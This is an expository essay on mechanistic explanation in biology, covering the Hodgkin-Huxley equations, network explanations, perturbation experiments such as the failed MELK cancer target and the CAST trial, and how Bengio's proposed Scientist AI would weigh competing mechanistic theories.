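### The dispute over the nerve impulse

The equations for the nerve impulse are the philosophers' main test case. A nerve cell signals by means of a brief change in the voltage across its membrane. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for this change, based on measurements of the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The equations add up the currents that sodium, potassium and other ions carry through the membrane. The one for potassium is

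I = g·q⁴·(V − E)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, E is the voltage at which potassium has no net flow, and g is the membrane's conductance to potassium when every route through it is open. The quantity q, which Hodgkin and Huxley wrote as n, lies between 0 and 1 and rises after the inside of the cell becomes more positive. They chose the fourth power because it matched the current's slow start. They calculated from the full set of equations that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, close to the 21.2 they measured.

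Hodgkin and Huxley had a possible mechanism in mind, in which charged particles in the membrane moved to let ions through. But they warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". Hunt, Erdemir and colleagues (2018) quote this warning in *The Spectrum of Mechanism-Oriented Models and Methods for Explanations of Biological Phenomena* when they classify the model as an incomplete account of how the nerve impulse might work.

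In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver agrees with this caution. He accepts that the model looks like a perfect covering-law explanation, since it combines laws of physics and chemistry with particular conditions and entails many features of the nerve impulse. But in 1952 nobody knew how the membrane changed its conductance. In Craver's view, the equations described this change, and biologists could explain it only after discovering ion channels and how they open and close.

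Craver is replying to Marcel Weber, who argued in 2005 that the explanation comes from the physical and chemical laws, which biologists apply to a particular kind of cell. The (V − E) part of the equation supports Weber, because it applies Ohm's law, and another physical law gives E from the potassium concentrations on either side of the membrane. In the squid's nerve fibre, potassium is about 20 times as concentrated inside as outside, which makes E about −75 millivolts. Doubling the concentration outside would change E to about −58 millivolts. But the laws don't explain why q depends on voltage, and without that dependence there would be no impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley obtained the dependence by fitting curves to their measurements.

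In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, Levy argues that the model's lack of molecular detail is not a defect, because the model explains the behaviour of a whole cell as the sum of many small events. Suppose each route through the membrane has four independent gates, each open with probability q. The route conducts only if all four gates are open, so the fraction of routes that conduct is q⁴. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this fraction rises from about 6% to about 66%. Whatever the gates are made of, the total current follows a smooth curve even though each route is either open or shut. In *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, Levy and Bechtel (2016) add that the impulse depends on changing ion concentrations as well as on molecular structure, and Hodgkin and Huxley could take the concentrations into account while knowing little about the molecules.

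Biologists later found that potassium channels do have four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor. This supports Levy's reading of the equations, but nobody had this evidence in 1952. At that time the equations explained how changes in conductance produce an impulse, but Craver is right that they didn't explain why the conductance changes.

David Kaplan and Craver have proposed a general rule for such cases. A model explains a phenomenon only if its variables stand for parts, activities or other features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between them stand for causal relations in the mechanism. A model that meets this standard shows where someone could intervene, or in their phrase, which Hunt and colleagues quote, it reveals "knobs and levers". Hill's formula fails for haemoglobin, because no part of the molecule corresponds to an n of 2.8. The potassium equation gives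 a mixed result:

| Term | What it stands for | What biologists knew in 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| V | Voltage across the membrane | They could measure it and set it |
| E | Voltage at which potassium has no net flow | They could calculate it from concentrations, and change it |
| g | Conductance with every route open | They could estimate it, but not say what the routes were |
| q | Chance that a gate is open | They had fitted values, but no known part |

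Applying the rule to each term, as here, is more useful than passing or failing a whole model. A writer can do this by listing what each symbol stands for and which values come only from fitting.

The rule may be too strict as a definition of explanation, though. Goodwin's model had no confirmed biological counterpart for about 30 years, but it could already explain why one kind of loop can oscillate and another can't. Brigandt, Green and O'Malley (2016), in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*, say that systems biology aims to find general design principles like this one as well as to explain specific mechanisms.

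### Explanations from the shape of a network

Some explanations, which philosophers call topological, rely only on the pattern of connections in a system and mention neither particular parts nor rates. Philippe Huneman gives the example of an imaginary food web with 466 species. Two are hubs with many connections, and the other 464 have few. If one species dies out at random, the chance that it is a hub is about 0.4%. Huneman argues that losing any one of the others would leave the web's structure largely intact, and that this explains why the community is stable.

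Zhang (2021), in *Are topological explanations really free of mechanisms?*, finds gaps in this argument. A species with few connections may be the only link between two halves of the web, or the only food of a predator that would die out with it. Even if the web's structure survives, the population sizes may change, because a predator that loses its main prey will hunt others more heavily.

Zhang repairs the explanation by assuming that many of the 464 species are connected only to hubs. If one of these species is prey and dies out, the hub that ate it can spread its hunting over many others, so no other species suffers much. The repaired explanation contains a mechanism, since it describes what the species do and in what order. But Zhang argues that this mechanism contributes nothing to the explanation, because the community would be just as stable if a different species had died out, as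 long as the pattern of connections stayed the same.

Zhang makes the same argument about the brain. Its regions form a small-world network, in which most connections are local but a few long ones keep every region within a few steps of every other. Some researchers use this to explain why the brain needs little energy to move from one overall state to another. He adds the missing mechanism, a signal that travels along the connections, and again finds that it doesn't matter which regions the signal starts from and reaches.

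Zhang is right that these explanations are incomplete without a mechanism, but his test for whether the mechanism matters is too narrow because it swaps one species for another without changing what they do. If the hub predators couldn't switch to other prey, the connections would be the same at the start, but losing one species could now harm the predator and everything that depends on it. The ability to switch makes a difference, so it belongs in the explanation.

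Research on the body's clock shows that both the pattern and the strength of connections can matter. In mammals, the neurons that keep daily time have periods ranging from about 21 to 26 hours when separated, but they share a rhythm when connected. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe simulations in which small-world networks of such cells synchronized about as well as fully connected ones, and better than networks in which cells were connected only to their neighbours. The pattern explains this difference because the modellers compared networks with different patterns. But Arthur Winfree found in 1967 that even in a fully connected network, oscillators with different natural speeds don't synchronize at all until the connections are strong enough. A diagram of the network would look the same above and below that strength, so it wouldn't show whether the oscillators synchronize.

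### Signs that words and arrows will mislead

Words and arrows are usually enough when no step in a chain affects an earlier one and the question is only what happens if a step fails. Feedback is the clearest sign that they won't be enough. Negative feedback is especially easy to misjudge because people expect it to keep things steady. A thermostat holds a room near one temperature, but the heating responds late, so the temperature keeps rising and falling around the target. A writer who claims that a system with a feedback loop settles, oscillates or stays switched on should support the claim with a calculation.

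Thresholds are another sign that a mechanism needs equations, particularly when a part activates itself. Del Olmo and colleagues model a protein that is activated by a stimulus and, once active, helps activate more of itself. With one set of their values and no feedback, 20% of the protein ends up active. With feedback, the same stimulus leaves either about 20% or about 79% active, depending on how much was active at the start. If the feedback were twice as strong, about 92% could stay active even after the stimulus ended. "The protein activates itself" correctly describes both versions with feedback, but the change is permanent only in the version with stronger feedback.

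Arrows also mislead when one part has competing effects. In the mammalian clock, enzymes called casein kinases add phosphates to PER2. A phosphate at one site leads the cell to destroy PER2, while phosphates in another region delay its destruction. "The kinase phosphorylates PER2" describes both cases, and two arrows with opposite signs don't show which effect is stronger. To predict whether a drug that blocks the kinase would make PER2 last longer, a biologist needs to know how much each site contributes.

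Finally, any question about how much or how fast needs numbers, even if the mechanism is simple. A biologist who doesn't know the constants can still try a realistic range, as Goldbeter did, and report which values produce the phenomenon. Sometimes the equations also narrow the range. When Goodwin's loop has equal decay rates and is just steep enough to oscillate, its period is about 5.2 times the half-life of its molecules. A 24-hour rhythm would then need half-lives of about 4.6 hours, while half-lives of ten minutes would give a period of less than an hour.

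## Testing a mechanism in the laboratory

Goldbeter's equations couldn't show whether the fly's clock protein PER blocks its own gene directly, so researchers had to find out by experiment. Biologists test a proposed mechanism mainly by intervening on its parts, and each kind of intervention can rule out some mistakes but not others.

### Removing, restoring and activating a part

The most common test is to remove a part, for example by deleting its gene, and see whether the phenomenon changes. If it does, the part makes a difference, at least under the conditions of the experiment. But this doesn't show what the part does, and the change may be indirect. The researcher may also have damaged something else by accident.

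Restoring the removed part helps to rule out accidental damage, and restoring altered versions can show which of its features matter. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism and reconstitution of circadian transcription in cyanobacteria*, used both methods on a photosynthetic bacterium in which some genes are most active at dusk and others at dawn. One protein, RpaA, controls both groups. When RpaA carries a phosphate, it helps RNA polymerase attach to a dusk gene, but at a dawn gene it sits where RNA polymerase would attach. Without RpaA, cells lost the daily rhythm of the dusk gene. A normal copy of RpaA restored the rhythm, but versions altered at a point where RpaA touches RNA polymerase did not.

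This seemed to show that each of these contacts is essential. But RpaA also switches on the genes for two of the clock's own proteins, so the altered versions might have stopped the clock by leaving it short of those proteins. The researchers gave the cells an extra copy of those genes that didn't depend on RpaA. The same altered versions then produced a strong rhythm, so the protein shortage had caused the earlier failure.

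Researchers can also activate a part where it is normally off. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the fly gene *eyeless* in tissues that normally become legs, wings and antennae, and extra eyes grew there. The gene is therefore enough to start an eye in those tissues, though they must already contain everything else an eye needs. Activation can mislead too, because a cell that makes far more of a protein than usual may respond abnormally.

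### Perturbing two parts together

When Fang and colleagues altered two of RpaA's contacts at once, the rhythm almost disappeared, even in cells with the extra clock genes. Either contact could largely make up for the loss of the other, and altering only one at a time could not have shown this.

To interpret such a result, a researcher compares it with the growth expected if the two changes act independently. If cells without A grow at 90% of the normal rate and cells without B at 80%, cells without both should grow at about 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If they grow at only 30%, A and B can probably substitute for each other. If they grow at 80%, A and B may belong to the same series of steps, since disrupting a second step does little further harm once the series is already disrupted.

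Double mutants can also reveal the order of steps. In the *lac* operon, a mutant repressor that would otherwise stay bound to the operator has no effect if a second mutation prevents it from binding there, which shows that the operator acts after the repressor.

### When a real part looks irrelevant

Removing a part may change nothing even though the part normally contributes to the phenomenon. One reason is redundancy: if either A or B is enough to switch on C, deleting one of them leaves C on. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, but only about 1,000 are essential for survival under standard laboratory conditions. In 2016 Michael Costanzo and colleagues reported on more than 23 million yeast strains, each with changes in two genes. They found about 550,000 pairs for which the double mutant grew worse than expected from the two single mutants.

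Another reason is compensation, in which the cell responds to the loss by changing something else. The researcher then compares a normal cell with a reorganized one, not with the same cell minus one part. This complicates Woodward's account of causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires models of mechanisms to be modular, meaning that someone could change one variable without disrupting the relations among the others. A cell that reorganizes itself after a deletion may not meet this condition.

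In 2015, Andrea Rossi and colleagues described a clear case of compensation in zebrafish. They blocked the gene *egfl7* with a knock-down reagent, which reduces a gene's output without changing the gene, and the fish developed severe blood vessel defects. Fish with a mutated *egfl7* gene looked almost normal. To check whether the reagent was causing the defects by harming something else, the researchers also gave it to the mutants. It should then have harmed them as much as normal fish, but it harmed them less. The mutants were also making more of some related proteins, while the knocked-down fish were not. So the gene does matter, and the mutants had compensated for its loss.

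### MELK, a cancer target that failed

The protein MELK presented the same puzzle, with knock-down and deletion giving different results. MELK is a kinase that cells make in large amounts when they divide. Settleman, Sawyers and Hunter (2018), in *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer*, counted 33 papers since 2005 that supported it as a target for cancer drugs. Many of the papers offered several kinds of evidence:

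| Evidence | Papers | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours make more MELK than normal tissue | 20 | Tumours contain many dividing cells |
| Patients whose tumours make more MELK do worse | 15 | Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous and make more MELK |
| Knocking down MELK slows cancer cells or tumours | 23 | The reagents can affect other genes |
| Drugs that inhibit MELK do the same | 19, of which 15 used the drug OTS167 | The drugs can block other proteins |

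In *MELK is an oncogenic kinase essential for mitotic progression* (2014), Yubao Wang and colleagues used RNA interference, in which short RNAs cause a cell to destroy a gene's messenger RNA, to knock down MELK in cells from basal-like breast cancer, an aggressive form of the disease. The cells almost stopped forming colonies. When they transplanted these cancer cells into mice, every mouse in the control group developed a tumour within two months, but none did if the knock-down began straight after the transplant. Companies developed MELK inhibitors, and four clinical trials of one of them, OTS167, began.

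Lin, Giuliano and colleagues then disrupted the MELK gene itself in *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials* (2017). CRISPR uses a guide RNA to direct a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, and the cell's faulty repair of the cut often disables the gene. Melanoma cells with disrupted MELK doubled every 16.8 hours on average, compared with 16.9 hours for controls.

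The researchers also ran 91 competitions, testing seven MELK guides in each of 13 cancer cell lines. In each competition, they gave a guide to some of the cells in a dish, marked those cells with a fluorescent protein and measured whether their share of the population fell. In seven breast cancer lines, guides aimed at two genes that cells need to copy their DNA reduced the share 5- to 100-fold. No MELK guide reduced it more than 2.5-fold in any line, and guides aimed at a harmless stretch of DNA had about the same effect. The researchers began measuring three days after the cells received the guides, so the cells had little time to compensate.

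OTS167 still slowed the growth of cells without MELK. In one breast cancer line, it halved growth at an average of 11 nanomolar when MELK was disrupted and 10 nanomolar when it wasn't. The drug must therefore have slowed these cells by acting on something else.

Several people who had worked on the 2014 paper reached a similar conclusion in *MELK is not necessary for the proliferation of basal-like breast cancer cells* (Huang, Seo and colleagues, 2017). They made a more selective inhibitor, which blocked 4% of about 140 kinases almost completely, while OTS167 blocked 67% at the same concentration. The selective drug slowed cells only at much higher doses. They also attached a tag to MELK that let them destroy the protein within four hours. The cells had MELK until then, so they had no chance to adapt to its loss beforehand, and they still grew normally for nine days.

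Huang and colleagues then used the old knock-down reagents on cells that had no MELK, as Rossi had done with the zebrafish mutants. The mutants' resistance had pointed to compensation. But the reagents slowed the cells without MELK almost as much as normal ones, which showed that the reagents were harming something other than MELK.

One result from 2014 was harder to explain. Wang's team had added a form of MELK that one of the reagents couldn't affect, and the cells had recovered. Recovery after a part is restored is supposed to rule out accidental damage. Huang and colleagues suggested that the reagent might have another target, whose loss harms cells only when MELK is also missing. This would explain both the recovery and the reagent's harm to cells without MELK, but nobody had identified that target.

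In *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity but is not required*, Giuliano, Lin and colleagues (2018) looked for conditions in which MELK might still matter. Cells without it grew normally at low density, with little oxygen or sugar, and with chemotherapy drugs. They produced tumours in mice after 23 of 34 injections, compared with 24 of 34 for controls. To test whether cells had compensated for losing MELK, the researchers gave the selective inhibitor to cells with and without it. A dose that removed nearly all the MELK affected neither, and higher doses slowed both equally. MELK levels in patients' tumours closely followed how many cells were dividing, which explains why MELK is linked with poor survival without causing it.

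In *Correction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018), the original team accepted that its reagents had substantial effects on other genes but stood by its conclusion that MELK plays a role in cancer cell growth. The team had found that disrupting MELK slowed one cell line when it started with 250 cells in a well, but not with 25,000. It also argued that cell lines grown from a single cell without MELK may come from the few cells that don't need it. This can't explain all of Giuliano's results, because cells not selected this way also formed tumours in mice at least as well without MELK as with it. There is strong evidence that most cancer cells don't need MELK, but it is less clear whether some need it when they are sparse.

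The idea persists even though much of the evidence for it has not held up. Jangir, Patidar and colleagues (2026), in *The role of MELK in cancer*, still describe the protein's importance as actively debated, and many of the studies they review rely on knock-down or OTS167. They report that one trial of OTS167 ended in 2021 because it recruited patients too slowly, and that another, in breast cancer, was still recruiting.

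### Rebuilding a clock from purified parts

Removing parts one at a time can show that each is needed, but not that the list of parts is complete. To test whether it is complete, researchers can purify the parts, combine them and see whether the phenomenon appears. The best-known success is the clock that controls RpaA.

In cyanobacteria, phosphates go on and off the protein KaiC in a daily cycle even when the cell is making no new RNA or protein. Many biologists had instead assumed that daily clocks depend on genes that repress themselves, as in Goodwin's model. In 2005 Takao Kondo's group in Japan mixed KaiC with two other proteins, KaiA and KaiB, and with ATP, which supplies the phosphates. The amount of phosphate on KaiC rose and fell about once a day. *A Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock Based on the Kai Oscillator* reports that this continued for at least three cycles.

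Two further results made it likely that this was the cell's own clock rather than some other rhythm the proteins could produce. Its period barely changed with temperature, which is typical of daily clocks, whereas most chemical reactions speed up when warmed. When the group used mutant forms of KaiC, the periods in the test tube matched those of bacteria with the same mutations.

Later experiments explained how the mixture keeps time. KaiA makes KaiC add phosphates to itself, and KaiC passes in a fixed order through four forms, which differ in which of its sites carry phosphates. One of these forms works with KaiB to block KaiA, so KaiC loses its phosphates and the cycle starts again. The result is a delayed negative feedback loop that involves no genes.

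van der Vlist, de Vries and Kamenz (2025), in *In vitro reconstitution of biological oscillators*, point out that rebuilding also lets researchers vary conditions in ways that a living cell wouldn't allow. For example, Li, LiWang and Subramaniam (2025), in *Reconstitution of circadian clock in synthetic cells reveals principles of timekeeping*, put the three proteins into artificial membrane bubbles. The clock became less reliable when the bubbles were smaller or contained less protein. Cells may make large amounts of the clock proteins partly to avoid this problem, which doesn't arise in a test tube.

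A rebuilt mechanism can therefore produce a phenomenon without including everything the cell uses. According to *PERspectives on circadian cell biology*, the three proteins account for the rhythm and its period, but in the cell the clock's robustness comes from its links with gene expression. Fang and colleagues rebuilt some of these links by adding DNA, RpaA and the proteins that control RpaA. The mixture made RNA in a daily rhythm for several days. They couldn't keep the bacterium's own RNA polymerase working for that long, so they used a viral one, which RpaA can block but not recruit. The longest experiment therefore shows how the clock can switch genes off rhythmically, but not how it switches them on.

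### Changing the part and changing the whole

The clock also raises the question of how to tell the parts of a mechanism from its causes and effects. A virus causes a disease, but the rhythm in the test tube consists of KaiC molecules gaining and losing phosphates. Abdin and colleagues find that diagrams of how drugs work often use the same arrows for both relations.

Craver proposed a test in 2007, which he called mutual manipulability. A component is a working part of the mechanism for some behaviour if it meets three conditions:

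- It is physically part of the system.
- Some intervention on the component changes the system's behaviour.
- Some intervention on the system's behaviour changes what the component does.

For example, damage to the hippocampus, a region of the brain, makes a mouse worse at finding its way through a maze, and putting a mouse in a maze changes the activity of cells in its hippocampus. Craver wanted the test to exclude background conditions. Stopping someone's heart would stop them from solving a word puzzle, but solving the puzzle hardly affects the heart. The test excludes the heart less well in the mouse's case, because running through a maze speeds up its heart.

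In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected that nobody can intervene on the whole in the way the test requires. Under Woodward's definition, an intervention on one variable can show whether that variable affects a second only if the intervention doesn't also change the second by a separate route. Pushing a barometer's needle is therefore a valid way to test whether the needle affects the weather, but changing the air pressure isn't, because air pressure affects the weather without going through the needle.

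Suppose someone changes the rhythm of KaiC phosphorylation by adding more KaiA. They can do this only by changing what some KaiC molecules do. The rhythm consists of the molecules' behaviour, so that behaviour isn't a later effect of the new rhythm. The intervention therefore changes the whole and its parts together, which philosophers call a fat-handed intervention. The result looks just like one cause with two effects, so it can't show that the whole acts on its parts.

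Woodward replies by amending the definition so that an intervention on a whole may also change the things that make it up. Baumgartner and Gebharter answer that researchers then can't use the experiment to distinguish a part of the mechanism from a separate effect of the same intervention. They suggest inferring that something is a part if many attempts to change the whole without changing that thing or other suspected parts have all failed. This conclusion is always provisional, because a later attempt could succeed.

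In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich gave a more practical answer. They accept that wholes don't cause changes in their own parts. A researcher who puts a mouse in a maze sets the conditions that start the mechanism, and those conditions cause the hippocampus to respond. Damaging the hippocampus shows that it affects how well the mouse finds its way. Together, the two experiments show that the hippocampus lies on a causal path from the start of the process to its result. This avoids the impossible intervention and describes what laboratories do. But it doesn't solve the problem of the mouse's heart, so researchers still have to separate specific contributions from general support.

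### Predicting a held-out intervention

People who propose a mechanism usually know the results it has to explain, and can adjust the mechanism until it fits. Testing it on a held-out intervention prevents this, because they have to predict the result before seeing it.

*Inferring causal molecular networks* (Steven Hill and colleagues, 2016) describes the HPN-DREAM challenge, which applied this idea to causal graphs of signalling in breast cancer cells. For each of 32 combinations of four cell lines and eight stimuli, such as growth factors, the organizers measured about 45 proteins with phosphates attached, over time and with different kinase inhibitors. The 74 teams received part of the data and submitted a graph for each combination, more than 2,000 in all. The organizers kept back the results for a drug that inhibits mTOR, a kinase that helps control growth.

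If a graph is right, inhibiting mTOR should change the proteins that can be reached from mTOR by following one or more arrows, and no others. Teams gave each arrow a confidence score, so the organizers could rank the proteins by how strongly a graph linked them to mTOR. They scored each graph by the chance that a protein that changed in the experiment ranked above one that didn't. For example, if two proteins changed and three didn't, there are six pairs to compare. A graph that ranks five of them correctly scores 5/6, or about 0.83, while guessing would score 0.5 on average.

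Several methods did clearly better than chance, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn causes from data. But using known biology generally helped, so a good score could come partly from existing knowledge rather than from the data. A separate task with simulated data hid the proteins' names so that teams couldn't rely on what they already knew.

The scoring also didn't test arrows between proteins that mTOR doesn't affect, because it relied on inhibiting mTOR. The graphs mTOR → A → B and mTOR → B → A would also get the same score if both proteins changed, even though they predict different effects of inhibiting A. Distinguishing them would take another held-out intervention.

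### A microprocessor whose workings were known

Methods for studying the brain are hard to judge because nobody knows the correct explanation to check their results against. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried some of them on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They treated its 3,510 transistors as neurons and three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

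The researchers disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for all three games and some for none. Others were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but these transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that many programs could use. A careless researcher might have wrongly concluded that they were specific to that game. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, though their job had nothing to do with brightness.

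If running a game also changes the activity of the transistors it needs, those transistors would pass Craver's test. They should pass, because they are real parts of the mechanism, but passing doesn't show what they do. Jonas and Kording also found structure in the data with several other methods, including ones that look for causal influence between regions, but none of these methods revealed how the chip processes information.

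Brains differ from chips in many ways, and a good experimenter would probably have chosen simpler behaviours than whole video games. Running a program that only adds two numbers, for example, would make the adding circuit much easier to find.

### How often mechanistic claims survive

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. It completed only 50 experiments from 23 papers, partly because the original papers left out much of the detail. The team couldn't write a full protocol for any of the 193 without asking the original authors for more information.

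Timothy Errington and colleagues published the overall results in 2021. Where the original experiment had found an effect, the median effect in the repeat was 85% smaller. The team also judged 112 effects by five criteria, such as whether the repeat was statistically significant in the same direction. Fifty-one of them (46%) met at least three criteria. That share was 40% where the original had reported an effect and 80% where it had reported none.

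A project led by Bruno Lemaitre reviewed the whole field of fruit fly immunity. In a 2025 report, the team assessed 1,006 main claims from 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011, mostly by checking them against later research. Other work had confirmed 61% of the claims and contradicted 7%, but nobody had independently tested 24%. The team chose 45 of these untested claims to check in the laboratory, and 38 failed. It didn't choose them at random, so the failure rate for all the untested claims may be lower. Still, a claim may have gone uncontradicted for years only because nobody has checked it.

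These figures don't directly measure how often mechanisms are right, because an experiment can be repeatable and still support the wrong mechanism. When Huang and colleagues repeated the 2014 MELK experiment with the same knock-down reagents, the cells slowed down again. It took different kinds of intervention to show that the explanation was wrong.

A mechanism can also be right about one step and wrong about what follows from it. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many premature heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. It seemed reasonable that a premature beat could set off a fatal rhythm, and that suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives. Many doctors were already prescribing such drugs when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the idea.

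The trial admitted only patients whose premature beats a drug had already suppressed, so this step in the mechanism had worked for all of them. Researchers then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on the placebo.

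The premature beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death. That would explain why suppressing them didn't help, but not why the drugs did harm. Both drugs block sodium channels, which slows the electrical signal through the heart muscle. In a damaged heart, a slow signal can probably circle back and start a fatal rhythm. The mechanism doctors relied on didn't include this effect, and measuring premature beats couldn't have revealed it.

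## Designing a Scientist AI that answers with mechanisms

Doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide before CAST relied on a single mechanism, and nobody had estimated how likely it was to be wrong. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to weigh many competing theories and answer with a probability that accounts for all of them. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that a drug will kill, the answer should reflect that risk. They also want people to be able to read the theories the way they read a biologist's account of a mechanism.

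### Theories weighted by fit and brevity

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide a Scientist AI into a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data, and a separate neural network, which uses the theories to answer questions. They compare this to the board game Go. Its rules fit on one page of computer code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. Similarly, the laws of physics are short, but using them to predict a molecule's properties takes simulations that need a lot of computing power. Because the two jobs are separate, the theories can be readable even if the network isn't. The world model can also generate artificial examples to train the network, so the network needs less real data.

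The weight of each theory depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is:

weight ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−L)

The first term is the probability that the theory assigns to the observed data. L is the theory's length in bits in some chosen language. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. A theory can be any length, but a long one has to fit the data much better than a short one to get the same weight.

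Ideally, the AI would answer a question by averaging the predictions of all possible theories according to their weights. Nobody can list all possible theories, so the network learns to approximate this average. It also has to allow for causes that the question doesn't mention. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, it is easy to estimate how likely grass is to be wet if it is raining, but estimating how likely rain is if the grass is wet means considering snow, sprinklers and anything else that could have wet it. Similarly, a biologist who finds a gene switched off has to consider everything that could have caused that.

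The theories are meant to be sparse causal models, in which each variable has only a few direct causes. They can be written in words or mathematics. A preference for shorter theories encourages sparsity. If a gene is on or off depending on which of ten other genes are on, a complete table of its behaviour can need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, compared with 8 if it depends on only three.

### A worked example

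Suppose biologists want to explain how a cell responds to a signal. One theory leaves out a protein, B, and takes 40 bits to write. Another makes B a necessary part of the mechanism and takes 45 bits. If both fit the existing data equally well, the odds are 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, against B.

Researchers then delete the gene for B, and the cell stops responding. The theory with B gave this result a probability of 0.9. The theory without B gave it only 0.01, to allow for accidental damage. The odds in favour of B become

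1/32 × 0.9/0.01 ≈ 2.8

A second independent result of the same kind multiplies the odds by 90 again, to about 250 to 1. The last column of the table averages the two theories' predictions, as the AI would.

| Stage | Odds | Probability that B is a part | Chance that the next deletion stops the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any deletion | 32 to 1 against B | 3% | 4% |
| After one result | 2.8 to 1 for B | 74% | 67% |
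| After two results | 250 to 1 for B | 99.6% | 90% |

The second result counts this much only if it is independent of the first. If a reagent stops the response by harming something other than B, as with MELK, it will probably stop it again whichever theory is right, so the second result adds almost no evidence.

The calculation also assumes there are only two theories. Suppose we add a third, in which B plays no part but the deletion method damages something else the cell needs. This theory takes 43 bits and gives the first result a probability of 0.9. After the first result, the probability that B is involved is now only 19%, and accidental damage is the leading explanation at 75%. If the response also stops when researchers remove B by an unrelated method, and the damage theory gives that result a probability of 0.01, the probability that B is involved rises to 95%.

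The AI can therefore be badly overconfident if it overlooks a good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, which can't reveal a peak nobody has visited. They suggest giving the AI every theory scientists have already proposed. This would have helped with MELK, since biologists knew that reagents can affect other genes, but it wouldn't help with a mechanism nobody has thought of.

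### Why biological concepts survive beside physics

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI with a preference for short theories would still use biological concepts, because they make predictions computationally feasible. Such a preference might seem to favour physics, since the basic equations of quantum physics are short and apply to every molecule in a cell, while biologists need separate accounts for thousands of phenomena.

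To weigh a theory, the AI has to work out how probable the theory makes the data. It can do this with quantum physics for a very small system, but for a whole cell the calculation is far too large, and a poor approximation would tend to give the observed data too low a probability. A theory about repressors and operators needs much less computing, so in its own domain it can get more weight than quantum physics, though it is less general and less exact.

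This partly answers Franklin-Hall's question about where to stop adding detail, since a theory that described every atom would take too much computation to use. But it doesn't guarantee that the AI will choose parts that biologists recognize. A single score that combined the levels of 200 proteins might predict a cell's behaviour well and with little computation, even though biologists had no name for it. The practical level of detail also depends on the computer, so with more computing power the AI might favour theories more detailed than its readers want.

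### The Predictor and the Explainer

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes the 2026 version of the design, which works with statements that are either true or false. The Predictor takes a statement and some context and gives the probability that the statement is true. The Explainer proposes a few unobserved statements that would help explain the answer, and can arrange them in a chain or a graph. The Predictor then estimates how likely these statements are. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likens the Explainer to a scientist proposing a theory.

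The researchers compare an explanation to a sketch of a mathematical proof. Someone unsure about a conjecture may become more confident after seeing the main steps of a proof and judging that each is likely to work.

The *lac* operon shows how this could work for a mechanism. Suppose the question is whether deleting *lacI* will make *E. coli* produce β-galactosidase without lactose. The Explainer proposes the statement "*lacI* encodes a protein that blocks *lacZ*", and the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.8. The Predictor also gives the enzyme a 0.95 chance of appearing if the statement is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. The answer is then

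0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78

The AI could sample several sets of statements and average the results. The final probability might then come from several rival mechanisms, so a reader would need to see how much each contributed.

The design also separates measurements from written claims. A direct measurement can enter the training data as a fact, but a paper's conclusion enters only as a record that its authors claimed it. A paper supporting MELK as a cancer target, for example, would be recorded this way. The Explainer would have to consider "cancer cells need MELK" as a possible reason for the claim, but it could also propose that the reagents harm other genes. This second explanation might account for many of the 33 papers, and the researchers expect the AI to favour explanations that account for many records at once. They describe what this sorting of facts and claims must achieve, but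 they don't give a procedure for it.

### How closely the output resembles a mechanism

The Explainer's output would resemble a mechanism sketch. It would connect a phenomenon to unobserved steps that might produce it, and the probabilities would show which steps are guesses.

But the design requires only statements, with an optional structure connecting them. The table compares this with what a description of a mechanism needs, using the *lac* operon as an example.

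| Element | A statement that could supply it | Required by the design? |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | "The cell makes β-galactosidase when lactose is its only sugar" | Yes, as the question |
| Part | "The cell contains a protein that binds the operator" | No |
| Activity | "Allolactose changes the repressor's shape, so it lets go of the DNA" | No |
| Place | "The operator overlaps the promoter" | No |
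| Order | "Allolactose binds before transcription starts" | Partly, since a cause can't come later than its effect |
| Rate | "Most of the repressor lets go within a minute" | No |

The Explainer could supply all of these, because it uses words. But a graph with an arrow from "the repressor is active" to "*lacZ* is off" would also meet the requirements without showing what the repressor does. In the 2025 version, Bengio and colleagues planned to let users ask for more detail about any part of an explanation. A biologist could then ask how the repressor keeps *lacZ* off, but would first have to notice that the detail was missing.

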